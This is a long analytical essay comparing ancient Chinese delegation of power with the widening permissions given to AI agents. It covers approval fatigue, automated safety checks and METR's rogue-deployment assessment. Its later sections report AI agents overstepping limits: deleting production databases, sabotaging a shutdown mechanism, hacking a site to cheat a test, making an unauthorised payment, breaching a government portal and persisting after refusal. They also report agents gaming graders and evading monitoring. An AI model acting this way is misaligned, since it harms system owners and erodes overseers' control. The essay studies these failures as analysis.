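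### How the Han dynasty weakened its princes

Liu Bang, the founder of the Han dynasty, came to power in the civil war after Qin's fall and tried a compromise. He kept commanderies in the west, around his capital, and let kings rule most of the east. Several of these kings were at first wartime allies, but he soon replaced nearly all of them with his relatives.

Jia Yi, a young adviser to Emperor Wen in the 170s BC, observed that the strongest of the early Han kings had generally rebelled first, according to the version of his argument that the historian Ban Gu preserved. The king of Changsha, who had only 25,000 households, had remained loyal although he was not related to the emperor. Jia Yi attributed this to the king's circumstances as well as his character. He recommended creating many weak kingdoms. In 164 BC, after Jia Yi's death, Emperor Wen divided the large kingdom of Qi among the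 sons of its first king.

The next emperor, Jing, wanted quicker results. He worried most about the king of Wu in the south-east, who had copper for minting coins and sea water for making salt, and so could pay for a government without taxing his people. The emperor's adviser Chao Cuo proposed to confiscate part of the kings' land. He argued that Wu would rebel whether or not the court took its land, but that if the court acted now, the revolt would come sooner and do less harm. This is the reasoning in Fearon's model of preventive war.

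Chao Cuo was right that Wu would fight. When the confiscations reached Wu in 154 BC, its king and six others rebelled. The emperor had Chao Cuo executed, hoping to satisfy them, but they kept fighting, and the emperor's generals took about three months to defeat them.

The revolt gave mixed evidence on Jia Yi's policy. Four of the seven rebels ruled parts of the old kingdom of Qi, so dividing Qi had not made its rulers loyal. But the king who held the central part of Qi did not join them, and the four spent the war besieging his capital instead of marching west with Wu. If one man had still ruled all of Qi and sided with the rebels, the emperor would have faced a much larger force.

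Emperor Jing then took away the kings' power to appoint their own senior officials. Finally, in 127 BC, Emperor Wu's adviser Zhufu Yan proposed that each king divide his land among all his sons. Until then the heir had inherited almost everything and his brothers had received nothing. The new holdings came under the neighbouring commanderies, so the kingdoms shrank with every generation. Zhufu Yan reminded the emperor that Chao Cuo's confiscations had caused a war. His own policy took nothing from the living kings and gave their younger sons a reason to support the court.

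This policy of dividing a kingdom among heirs could more than offset its growth. A kingdom growing at 1.2% a year, the lord's rate in the earlier invented example, would gain about 43% in a thirty-year generation. If three sons then divided it equally, each would have less than half of what his father started with. The policy works against premise 2 for as long as the court can stop the pieces from merging again.

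*Devolution in Chinese History* (McMullen, 2011) explains that opponents of enfeoffment in later debates treated the revolt of 154 BC as a warning. Supporters replied that the Han had survived the revolt and kept a form of enfeoffment, so the system could work even after a serious failure. They compared the dynasty to a tree whose branches would live on if someone attacked the trunk.

### Military governors who chose their own heirs

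By the Tang dynasty (618–907), counties and prefectures were the normal way to govern, but Taizong, the second Tang emperor, twice tried to bring back the older system of hereditary fiefs. According to McMullen, he failed because princes and high officials did not want to leave the capital for distant fiefs, and because officials did not trust princes with provincial power. From then on, a Tang "fief" usually meant a title and a yearly income from the treasury, worth from about two hundred to several thousand bolts of silk. This was close to what Li Si had proposed more than eight centuries earlier.

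The dynasty lost control of its provinces to appointed generals instead. The court had given military governors large standing armies and wide powers to defend its frontiers. Chen sees these posts as another case of rulers giving up control to get a determined defence. One of the governors, An Lushan, rebelled in 755, and the war lasted until 763. To end it, the court left several former rebel commanders in charge of provinces in the north-east. These men had their own armies, chose their own staff and, as McMullen puts it, "dictated their own successors".

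No law had made the posts hereditary, and in 781 Emperor Dezong tried to exercise his right to fill one. The governor of Chengde, in what is now Hebei, had died, and the emperor refused to let the governor's son succeed him. Other governors supported the son, since their own families could expect the same treatment. The fighting spread, and in 783 troops on their way to the front mutinied and drove the emperor out of his capital. He pardoned most of the rebel governors the next year.

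King Xuan had met the same objection when he interfered with the succession in Lu, although the lords of Lu had a hereditary claim and the governor's son had none. A governor who could pay an army from local taxes had an independent base, so the emperor's right to dismiss him was little more than formal. Premise 1 can therefore become true of an office after the appointment, if the holder gradually gains control of its money and soldiers.

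### Liu Zongyuan's case for counties

Liu Zongyuan (773–819), an official and essayist, was a boy when Dezong fled. His essay on enfeoffment became the best-known argument for the county system. Wang quotes the later writer Su Shi's view that even a sage returned to life could not change its reasoning.

Liu argued that the ancient kings used enfeoffment out of necessity, not because it was good. The Zhou founders could not abolish lordship because allied lords had helped them win. In his view, the system itself destroyed the Zhou, whereas Qin fell because of how it treated people. He observed that commoners rebelled under Qin, kingdoms under the Han, and generals in his own time, but that Qin's officials, the Han commanderies and the prefectures of his day did not.

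His Han example is the best evidence in the debate, and more informative than the fall of a single dynasty, because the same emperors used both systems at the same time. The comparison is still imperfect. The commanderies were mostly nearer the capital, and most Han kings were closely enough related to the emperor to hope for the throne, while governors had little prospect of gaining it.

Liu's claim about Qin has at least one exception. Zhao Tuo, a Qin county official in the far south, took over the troops of the surrounding commandery as the empire broke up and made himself a king. The Tang generals are a larger problem for Liu, because the court had appointed them too. He could answer that the court's mistake was giving them armies, and that ordinary prefects, who had none, stayed obedient. That answer is reasonable, but it means the county system works only if the court also keeps control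 of troops and revenue.

Liu also thought that counties served the general interest, because no family held a district as private property. His contemporary Han Yu reported the opposing view, that a lord who regards the land as his own will treat its people as his children.

### Gu Yanwu's reply

Gu Yanwu (1613–1682) developed that opposing view after living through the fall of the Ming dynasty to the Manchus. He wrote that enfeoffment concentrates power too much at the bottom and the county system concentrates it too much at the top. Yu (2018), in *明清之际封建与郡县之辨再探*, finds that critics repeatedly made the second complaint. By then counties were so firmly established that enfeoffment was almost the only idea available to anyone who wanted to limit the centre's power.

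Gu partly blamed the Ming collapse on emperors who had taken power from the princes and left nobody in the provinces able to defend the dynasty. He also thought the county system governed people badly in ordinary times. A magistrate could not serve in his home district and usually held his post for no more than four years, so he left before he knew the place well. His clerks stayed for life and often passed their jobs to their sons.

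Other writers had worried about the clerks long before. Ye Shi (1150–1223) remarked sardonically that officials were no longer enfeoffed, but clerks were. The court had made its officials easy to replace, but much of the real authority had moved down to the clerks, whom it did not replace. Clerks had no armies and could not threaten the throne, but a magistrate who depended on them for every local fact could not control them very well.

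Gu did not want to bring back the Zhou lords. As McMullen describes his plan, he would have kept the counties but appointed local men to run them. After probation, a successful magistrate could pass the post to a relative. Gu also wanted to remove the layers of inspectors between the magistrates and the court. He expected a magistrate to take good care of a county that his family would keep, much as Chen's fief holder invests more in defending his revenue. He thought a single county would be too small to rebel.

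The last part of the plan is the weakest. Hereditary magistrates would remain harmless only if the emperor could stop them from combining or absorbing their neighbours, which the Zhou kings could not do with their lords. Duan started with one city in Zheng and added others, and the small kingdoms carved out of Qi joined a much larger revolt.

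## What AI agents are given and how the grant widens

AI agents, like the Tang military governors, start with powers delegated by someone else. Premise 1 is true of them if they can use those powers without asking permission, and by late 2026 many can. Some agents are granted much more power than others, though, and some grants have grown without anyone deciding that they should.

### Files, money and memory

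Programmers have made some of the broadest grants. A programming agent reads and edits the user's files, runs commands, and uses whatever passwords and access keys the user supplies. Permission to run commands is broad because a program the agent runs can do nearly anything the user's account can do, including deleting files or sending them elsewhere.

Agents also ask for more access as they work. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by Anthropic, examined why the company's programming agent, Claude Code, stopped on its own. In 12% of cases, it lacked credentials or access it needed. A user who wants the job finished has a good reason to supply them and may forget to revoke them afterwards.

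Payment companies are making it easier to give agents money. Fortune (2026) reported in April that Mastercard, Visa and Stripe had all released systems for purchases by AI agents. American Express promised to protect customers from an agent's mistaken purchases if the agent is registered with the company. This protection lowers customers' risk and probably makes them more willing to give an agent their card.

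Some agents can see bank records too. Since May 2026, ChatGPT Pro subscribers have been able to link their bank accounts and ask about their finances. PYMNTS's *Plaid Gives Sierra’s AI Agents Live Access to Bank Accounts* contrasts this with Sierra's agents, which can request a customer's bank data during a conversation and use it to move a stalled application forward.

A user can also grant spending power without meaning to. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a journalist who asked OpenAI's Operator agent to find cheap eggs nearby. He expected a list of options, but the agent bought a dozen eggs for about $31 on his card.

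Many agents keep notes between sessions, so instructions and preferences carry over into later work. Some can start other agents and divide a job among them.

### A shop with an AI manager

A business owner can give an AI agent several of these powers at once, as the Zhou kings did with land, people and arms. In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a start-up that has AI agents run real businesses, put an agent called Claudius in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. It found suppliers, set prices and dealt with customers. It lost money at first, partly because mischievous staff talked it into selling them tungsten cubes far too cheaply.

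Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase with newer models, records of each item's cost, and a requirement to research prices and delivery times before quoting them. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared, and the business expanded to New York and London. But Claudius could not pay suppliers itself and had to go through a person for every purchase, so Premise 1 did not hold for its most important resource.

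*Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the vending machine experiment had grown within a year into AI-run stores and cafés. The grants to agents also grew. According to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*, the owners of Andon Market gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of making a profit. Luna advertised jobs, interviewed applicants and hired staff, but it also made scheduling mistakes and placed large, unnecessary orders.

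In Stockholm, Andon Labs put an agent called Mona in charge of a café. Mona read the lease and listed urgent tasks, including registering the business and meeting the deadline for a $13,000 deposit. It hired two baristas and sold 300 codes for free coffee for $952 to a customer who wanted to give them away. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* puts revenue for the first fourteen days at over $4,000.

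Revenue is a poor measure of success here, because the café was also spending quickly. Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* (2026) reported in May that the café had made more than $5,700 in sales but had less than $5,000 of its original budget left. In September, Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) relayed a local news site's report that the San Francisco shop had no customers and was losing money fast. Schäfer's *KI-Geschäft in San Francisco* also reported losses, although the staff were content.

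People kept final authority over at least one serious decision. A worker at the San Francisco shop arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts, and Luna recommended dismissal after issuing repeated warnings. Pandey (2026), in *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store*, reports that humans reviewed the decision and carried it out. According to Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, Luna had forgotten the policy it had written.

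Premise 1 holds for Luna and Mona across a wide range of everyday decisions. But a Zhou lord's fields produced a harvest every year, while the two agents mostly used up what they were given. Their owner was also running an experiment, and an ordinary shopkeeper might have taken the money back much sooner.

### How long users let an agent work

Most people give agents much less freedom than Andon Labs does. Anthropic's February study measured how long Claude Code worked in each turn before it finished, asked a question or the user interrupted it. Half of the turns lasted less than about 45 seconds. But the longest turns grew quickly, with the 99.9th percentile rising from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026.

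The rise was smooth, with no jumps when Anthropic released a new model. Anthropic infers that models were already capable of more autonomy than people gave them, and that some users were learning to trust the agent with more ambitious tasks. The longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January, while the number of users was doubling, so changes in who uses the product can also affect this figure.

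Experienced users also let Claude Code run without any manual approval more often. People with fewer than 50 sessions did so in roughly 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among people who had reached 750. Growing trust may explain some of the difference. But Claude Code required approval by default at the time, so newcomers may not have changed the setting yet, and people who disliked working with an agent had probably given up before their 750th session.

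In the same study, experienced users interrupted the agent in about 9% of turns, compared with about 5% for new users, which is evidence that experienced users had not stopped paying attention. Anthropic attributes the difference to people switching from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong. This is a reasonable way to supervise if the user notices the problem before the agent does something irreversible.

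In a sample of nearly a million actions by agents that other companies had built on Claude, only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. About 80% came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, and 73% appeared to involve a person in some way. Claude classified the actions, and when Anthropic checked, it found that Claude sometimes mistakenly classified actions as having human involvement.

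A small risk per action can add up over a long task. If each action had an independent 0.8% chance of being irreversible, a run of ten would include at least one irreversible action about 8% of the time, and a run of a hundred about 55% of the time. In practice, irreversible actions probably cluster in certain jobs, so many long runs would include none and a few would include several.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, found that each instruction led to around ten actions on average and sometimes more than a hundred. Users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and when to call it finished, but only about 20% of the decisions about how to carry out the plan.

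That division describes how many decisions each side makes, but not how much depends on them. Although it sounds like a sensible split between an owner and a manager, the study counts choosing which commands to run as execution, and a single badly chosen command can delete a company's database.

The people who knew most about the task delegated the most. An expert's instruction set off about twelve actions, compared with about five for a novice's. This is somewhat reassuring, because an expert can judge the result better than an inexperienced king could judge his regent.

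### Approval as a habit

In its original default mode, Claude Code showed the user a permission prompt before taking an action such as running a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users approved 97% of these prompts. That rate alone doesn't show whether users reviewed the prompts carefully or approved them out of habit, because most of the commands were probably safe and a careful reviewer would also have approved nearly all of them.

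Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company for what looked like an ordinary coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to an obviously dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers stopped about 17% of such commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Tiredness explains only part of this, because even near the start, about five in six testers approved the dangerous command. They were working in an artificial environment with nothing of their own to lose, and a programmer protecting her own company's data might check more carefully. But the testers also knew that somebody was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful than usual.

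Like a lord's bow to the king, an approval with these error rates provides little information. If one command in a hundred is dangerous, and people approve 97% of safe commands and 86.4% of dangerous ones, then about 0.9% of approved commands are dangerous, compared with 1% of all commands. This estimate is rough because it combines figures from real users and paid testers.

By June 2026, almost half of the active users of Claude Code's text-based version had written a standing rule that let commands run without approval. Nearly all of these rules either covered every command or let the agent run any program in a language such as Python. Anthropic considers the two essentially equivalent. The share of users with a standing rule was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

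An agent's grant can widen without any large decision. A user who has approved the same harmless command thirty times might write a rule to avoid approving it again. Each such rule lets the agent run matching commands without asking, including ones that nobody has seen yet.

Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code presented for approval, compared with 3% of its individual permission requests. They still had real authority over what the agent set out to do, even where their approval of individual steps had become mostly a formality.

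### Supervision by another AI system

Anthropic's remedy was an automated check that reviews each action in the user's place. It blocks actions that look irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's environment. After a block, the agent usually looks for a safer method or asks the user. The manual prompts return after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session.

The check blocked 937 of the experiment's 1,053 dangerous commands (89%), and its performance did not fall as sessions grew longer. Anthropic also published how often the check and the testers disagreed, and the remaining numbers can be calculated by subtraction.

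| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| Automated check blocked the command | 137 | 800 |
| Automated check allowed the command | 6 | 110 |

Requiring both approvals would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the check stopped alone. A person who clicks through every prompt therefore adds little protection against the machine's mistakes. Someone who saw only a few difficult cases might do better, but the experiment did not test that.

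Anthropic sells the product and benefits when people leave it running longer, so its own tests need some outside support. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked the check with commands designed to get past it. The check missed 12% of them at first. After Anthropic made improvements, it missed 7% in a test that included attacks Anthropic had never seen.

Data from real use support the same conclusion, though less clearly. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. Users were not randomly assigned to the two methods, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

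In August the check became the default for new sessions on several individual and team plans, and in October Anthropic announced the same change for most of its Claude apps. Users can choose another setting, but the default also applies to people who never think about how much autonomy to grant. Some employers set the default for their staff. Garner Health, for example, made the check the default for all 550 employees.

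People give up some control this way, but their wishes have more effect. The testers could refuse every dangerous command but refused about one in seven. A check that refuses most of them stops more of what the user would not have wanted. While it runs, it also suspends the broadest standing rules, which narrows some earlier grants.

But the user now depends on a second delegate, the check itself, which is hard for one person to supervise. A programmer can read a command and judge whether it is safe, but to judge whether the check works, she would need something like Anthropic's study of a thousand testers. Her employer can add its own prohibitions, but Anthropic decides most of what counts as dangerous. Some authority has therefore moved from the user to the staff of the company that built the agent.

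The arrangement also works badly if supervisor and worker make the same mistakes, as happened in Project Vend. Its organisers gave Claudius an AI chief executive, Seymour Cash, partly to make it less generous to customers. Discounts fell by about 80%, but Cash approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them, refunds tripled, and store credits doubled. Anthropic notes that both agents ran on the same model and shared many of its blind spots.

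The automated check has a narrower job than Cash did, and Anthropic tested it on that job. Even so, its high average success rate would be less reassuring if the remaining 11% were mostly mistakes the working agent is also likely to make. Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions when it makes high-stakes changes to live systems.

### Permissions that outlast their purpose

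A permission can also come to cover more because circumstances change, even though its terms stay the same. Wang and colleagues studied 695 publicly reported incidents from before mid-June 2026 in which people came to harm or experienced another failure while using or encountering an AI agent. One of the twelve types of failure they identified, "overextension of delegated authority", covers permissions granted for one purpose that gradually extend to others. They found it in 44 incidents, of which 28 involved agents that acted largely on their own and 16 involved agents whose users took part at each step.

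In the best-known case, Amazon assigned its programming agent Kiro to fix a fault in December 2025. Kiro inherited the elevated access of the engineer it was working for, which let it bypass the usual requirement that two people approve changes to live systems. It decided to delete and rebuild the whole environment, which took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours. Amazon tightened its review requirements only afterwards.

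The engineer had received that access because of their position, much as a Zhou lord's heir received an army because of his ancestor's position. Wang and colleagues point out that the agent also took the engineer's place in a system of approvals. The rule was written on the assumption that a person exercising judgment would hold the access.

An AI agent can still have access to material after the owner withdraws permission, even when the agent does very little. Microsoft's Copilot kept returning material from more than 20,000 code repositories after their owners had made them private, because copies were already stored elsewhere.

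Some grants are too wide from the beginning. At a company called PocketOS, a programming agent was doing routine work with an access key issued for managing web addresses. The key also allowed deletion of the company's live data, and the agent used it to erase the main database and its backups in about nine seconds. Wang and colleagues class this as a failure to leave time for intervention, but a narrower key would have prevented the deletion.

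In a much larger group, 261 of the 695 incidents, the agent went beyond what the user understood the current task to be. The egg purchase is one of these. The user was involved at each step in 170 of the 261, so close involvement does not rule out this kind of failure. An incident could belong to more than one group.

None of these counts measures how common the failures are. The two public databases behind them depend mostly on media reports, which favour dramatic cases, and nobody knows how many agents worked without trouble over the same period. The databases also miss permissions that are far too broad but haven't yet caused a problem, so they are a poor guide to how many such permissions exist.

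### Agents in customers' bank accounts

In October 2026, Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported for Axios that major American banks were finding unauthorised AI agents inside customers' accounts. The customers had generally given the agents permission, along with their passwords, but the banks had not authorised the access. CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* (2026) quotes Mills as saying that in many cases this was all that had happened.

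In other, more worrying cases, some banks had seen agents contact call centres or appear to take actions that their users had not requested. This evidence is thin, because the sources are unnamed and told Mills that many banks cannot tell whether a customer ordered a particular action. Morgan Stanley, which the sources say has begun blocking outside agents, denied having seen any "rogue AI agents" on its platforms.

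The banks also have a commercial reason to dislike the agents. American Banker's *Is the agentic payments wave leaving banks behind?* quotes a consultant, Daniela Hawkins, who warns that banks could lose touch with customers who open their AI agent instead of their bank's app. The security problem is still real, because sharing a password gives access to everything it unlocks, so a customer who wants help with a budget may also have handed over the power to move money.

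Banks already offer a narrower grant, read-only access. They have long let budgeting programs such as Quicken read a customer's transactions but not make any, and most are allowing AI agents the same access or moving towards it. An agent with this access can't make a transfer, so the customer doesn't have to rely on an instruction such as "don't transfer anything".

### AI agents that direct other AI agents

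When one agent directs others, the person who started the work is further removed from what the agents do. Typically, the person gives a task to a lead agent, which divides it into parts and writes new instructions for each helper. The helpers use their own tools and report back, and the lead agent combines their reports into an answer. The person sees the first instruction and the final answer, but may not see what each helper was told to do, which permissions it had or what the lead agent left out.

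Records of all this may exist, but someone has to read them, and there may be no single company that has them all. Anthropic can follow a complete session in Claude Code, its own product. When other companies build agents on its models, Anthropic sees the separate requests but has "no reliable way" to connect them into a single task. It may see an agent send an email without knowing which task it was for, or whether a person at the other company approved it.

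Restrictions can also get lost as agents delegate to other agents. Suppose a lead agent directs five helpers, each of them directs five more, and each handover has a 95% chance of passing on the instruction not to contact customers. The chance that all thirty helpers receive the instruction is only about 21%. With 99% reliable handovers, it would be about 74%. These numbers are invented, and a real system could copy important instructions word for word to every helper.

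An agent can also lose track of who has authority over it. During a vote on a name for Project Vend's AI chief executive, staff persuaded Claudius that an employee called Mihir had been elected chief executive. Claudius announced his election, and the human organisers had to restore the AI, Seymour Cash, to the post. Claudius also began negotiating an hourly wage with someone it wanted as a security guard, although it had no authority to employ anyone.

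Yang Hu, the steward who took over Lu, wanted power for himself, but nothing in Project Vend suggests that its agents had a similar motive. Anthropic suspects that training them to be helpful made them too eager to please, so a chain of delegates can stray from what its principal wants even if none of them is ambitious.

When agents pass work to other agents, limits built into access keys hold up better than written instructions. If the lead agent's key can only read a bank account, its helpers cannot use that key to make payments, however badly the lead agent briefs them. But this protection fails if agents can also grant access. At Anthropic, someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing records, and Claude tried to assign a role with full administrative control of the account before an automated check stopped it.

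## Whether AI agents gain strength of their own and use it against instructions

A Zhou lord could hold land and soldiers and still be weak and loyal, and an AI agent with wide permissions may do exactly what its user wants. Power shifts to the agent only if it also grows stronger relative to its principal (premise 2) and their interests diverge (premise 3). The models inside AI agents are improving very quickly, but most of that improvement comes from the companies that train them. Agents have sometimes taken money or computing power that nobody gave them, though there is little evidence yet that they can keep it. There is much stronger evidence that they sometimes ignore limits to finish a job.

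### Four kinds of growth

People who say that AI agents are accumulating capability may mean any of four things.

| What grows | Who mainly causes the growth | What remains if the user dismisses the agent |
|---|---|---|
| The model's ability | The developer, through training | The developer still has the model |
| Resources and access | Users and employers, occasionally the agent itself | Usually nothing, unless copies or outside accounts survive |
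| Stored knowledge of the principal's affairs | The user, by working with the agent every day | Whoever stores the notes may still have them |
| The principal's dependence | The principal, often under pressure from competitors | The skills and staff that the principal has lost do not come back at once |

Model ability is the most visible of these. METR (2026), a research group that tests AI systems, noted in June that agents could recreate complex programs without seeing the original code. This work would take a person weeks. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reports that Anthropic is developing its systems twice as fast as it did last year.

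A lord grew stronger from the land he was granted, because it fed the soldiers who protected it. An AI agent that runs a shop for a year does not become a better model by doing so. It improves when the developer trains a new model, which AI systems now help to do, and the shopkeeper can usually use the same model to check the agent's work, as if the king and every lord received equal reinforcements on the same day. The balance of power would then depend on who used the new model better, and a busy shopkeeper may not use it much. The developer gains either way, since both the agent and its checker now run on its product.

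An AI assistant stores more knowledge about its user through ordinary use. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, a theoretical paper, describes a hypothetical assistant that follows its user all day and has to rank a warning from work, messages about a school event and an alert that the user has not moved for hours. To do this well, it must know a great deal about her job, family and health. The paper also distinguishes the principal, who can withdraw the assistant's authority, from the owner, who keeps it running and can shut it down. These are often different parties, so a customer who withdraws her assistant's authority may leave years of notes with the company that ran it.

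People can become more dependent on an agent even if the agent doesn't change. According to a critic's list reproduced in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Claude now "leads" 26% of Anthropic's AI development tasks. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, answered that this was ordinary business. Premise 4 depends on whether Anthropic's engineers could take the work back, which the figure doesn't show.

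### Why researchers expected agents to seek power

The expectation that AI agents would gather resources came partly from a mathematical result. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) defines the power of a situation as, roughly, how well an agent could do from there, averaged over many possible goals. An agent with many options has more power in this sense than one with few.

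Suppose an agent can let someone switch it off, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose among three others. If its goal is equally likely to favour any of the four outcomes, staying on is the better choice for 75% of goals. If staying on offers 99 outcomes instead of three, the figure is 99%. The paper proved a general version of this for environments with the right kind of symmetry. Most goals are easier to reach with more options, so an agent can have reason to stay on even if it doesn't value survival or power for its own sake.

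The proof assumes an agent that acts perfectly in a world it fully understands, and it treats all possible goals as equally likely. But no trained model acts perfectly, and developers don't choose goals at random. Turner himself later argued, in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), that rewards in training strengthen whatever behaviour earned them, without necessarily producing a system that wants reward. In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), Gallow used decision theory to study a similar question. He found that agents with random desires tend to preserve their options and their desires, but he found no tendency to acquire resources as such.

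The result is best read as a warning about what to look for. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* says that extra resources or continued operation could help a system achieve some other objective, but whether it pursues them depends on the system and its constraints. The Zhou lords' goals were not random either. They cared about their ancestors' altars, their rank and their sons, and those particular aims made land useful to them.

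### Money and computing power that nobody gave them

Researchers can test whether agents are able to acquire resources by asking them to try, as Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues (2025) did at Britain's AI Security Institute. Their *RepliBench* tested five leading models on 86 tasks in 20 groups, including obtaining money and computers, copying a model and keeping the copy running. In 15 of the groups, the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. With the hardest versions of the tasks, the number of groups fell to nine.

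The models could rent computers but had trouble passing identity checks and keeping copies running for long. The researchers concluded that none posed a credible threat of copying itself in the real world. The models of late 2026 are far more capable, so this finding is reassuring mainly about the models of early 2025. The test also measured what models could do when instructed, and an agent that can rent a server when told to might never do so otherwise.

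A few agents have taken resources without being told to. Live Science's *An experimental AI agent broke out of its testing environment* reports that researchers found their agent, ROME, mining cryptocurrency on graphics processors meant for its training. Of the published cases, this comes closest to a lord's harvest, because computing power can earn money and money can rent more computing power. But the researchers owned the processors and could turn them off.

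In June 2026 an OpenAI model under test made an unauthorised payment from a cryptocurrency wallet that the testers had not given it, in order to complete its task (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). Its written reasoning included the question of whether it had permission, but then described the money as "effectively abandoned" because anyone could have found the wallet. The payment served the assigned task, so the agent probably did not gain money from it.

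OpenAI's agents also heavily used a website that wasn't theirs. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that outside researchers found roughly 17,000 posts on DSEwiki, a German software developers' site that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. Writing on somebody else's site lets agents leave information outside their developer's systems. The site's edit history preserved the pages, and the researchers used it to reconstruct what the agents had written.

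METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed whether the conditions existed for a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. Such agents would have an independent base for as long as they kept running. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how they monitored them. METR judged that the companies' agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but could not make them highly robust. It expected the robustness of such deployments to increase substantially within months.

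METR acknowledges that any company could have left the exercise without public notice before approving the release of its private information, and that METR sometimes omitted unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and did not think central. The finding is also limited to what agents could plausibly do, and METR does not report that any had set up a lasting deployment.

So premise 2 is only weakly true in this sense. Zheng's troops took the king's grain in 720 BC, and Zheng could use it to feed an army that it still had the next year. Most AI agents that exceed their permissions do so within a single task and have no comparable way to keep what they take for later.

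### Disobedience, misreading and over-persistence

An agent that does something its principal did not want may have disobeyed an instruction, misread it, or pursued the task past a limit it should have respected. These failures have different implications for premise 3. METR's June report helps separate them by plotting incidents by how far the agent knowingly went beyond its intended boundaries and how deceptive it was. A pure misreading scores low on both scales.

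An agent that misreads its instructions can still do serious damage. OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026), a machine-written entry in an incident database, reports that the model GPT-5.6 Sol deleted users' files and entire business databases after misinterpreting their instructions and permissions. A lord who misunderstood a royal order might have done equal damage while wanting only what the king wanted.

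Disobedience is clearest when the instruction is explicit. Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2025) told OpenAI's o3 model to allow its own shutdown, and it sabotaged the shutdown mechanism in 7 of 100 runs. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, September 2026) reports on an agent that removed an "obligation to be subservient". Neither case establishes that an agent carried an aim of its own from one task to the next, as a family of lords did over generations, though both sound like rebellion.

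Most of the OpenAI cases that reporters have described in detail look like over-persistence. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The models were taking a test of hacking skill, with many of their usual safeguards removed, and Hugging Face held the answers. They were cheating to score well on the test OpenAI had set and, as Fortune (2026) points out, weren't pursuing a goal of their own choosing.

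The breach of an Australian government website began on 19 June 2026, when an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian agency, the agent turned to a Medicare statistics portal run by another and retrieved both public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying it found no evidence of access to patient records, deleted data or continuing access. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

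In another case, OpenAI described a model as "highly persistent" after it downloaded 24 years of hospital-bed data from an unnamed government's website that had first refused its request. The model's reasoning included several questions about whether this was ethical. Continuing despite such doubts is closer to disobedience than never noticing the limit. Researchers could more easily distinguish disobedience from other causes if they repeated each task with the limit stated explicitly. Misreadings should then mostly disappear, over-persistence should become much rarer if it came from uncertainty about the rules, and the remaining violations would be disobedience.

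The Zhou kings faced something like over-persistence from their vassals. In 589 BC Jin attacked Qi without the king's permission, then sent him captives as if the war had been a service to him. But Jin gained from beating a rival, while an AI agent that breaks into a portal to finish a report gains nothing obvious beyond completing the task.

That doesn't make the behaviour harmless, and models may be learning it in training. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, thinks automated graders probably rewarded successful cheating in earlier training, since a grader that misses the cheating rewards the result. Forlini reports that in the hospital case, the grader marked some of the model's responses correct. On 6 October, a grader itself tried to upload fraudulent reports about its findings. OpenAI says it has since improved its grading, extended its monitoring and blocked models from the live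 internet during training and evaluation.

Premise 3 is therefore true of some agents in a narrow sense. They put more weight than their principals do on finishing the task, or appearing to finish it, and less on other people's rules. There is much less evidence that they have a lasting interest in power.

The published cases don't establish a rate either. OpenAI had listed 19 incidents by mid-October, most of them from May and June, and the review that uncovered the Medicare breach covered billions of test and training runs. Even if OpenAI found only one in every hundred such incidents, there would have been fewer than one per million runs, assuming "billions" means at least two billion. This estimate is very rough, since one incident can involve many runs and nobody outside the company can check what the list leaves out.

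The delay in finding these cases is easier to measure. OpenAI had documented the Medicare breach internally by 12 August, 54 days after it happened, and wrote to the Australian agency on 10 September, 83 days after it happened. The prime minister's office learned of it nine days later. Fortune (2026) adds that OpenAI's tests of its newer GPT-6 Astra found that the model's written reasoning reveals substantially less about possible misbehaviour than before. Investigators used this kind of reasoning to establish that an agent had doubted its permission, so future cases may be harder to classify as well as to find.

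### Why METR judged the risk low

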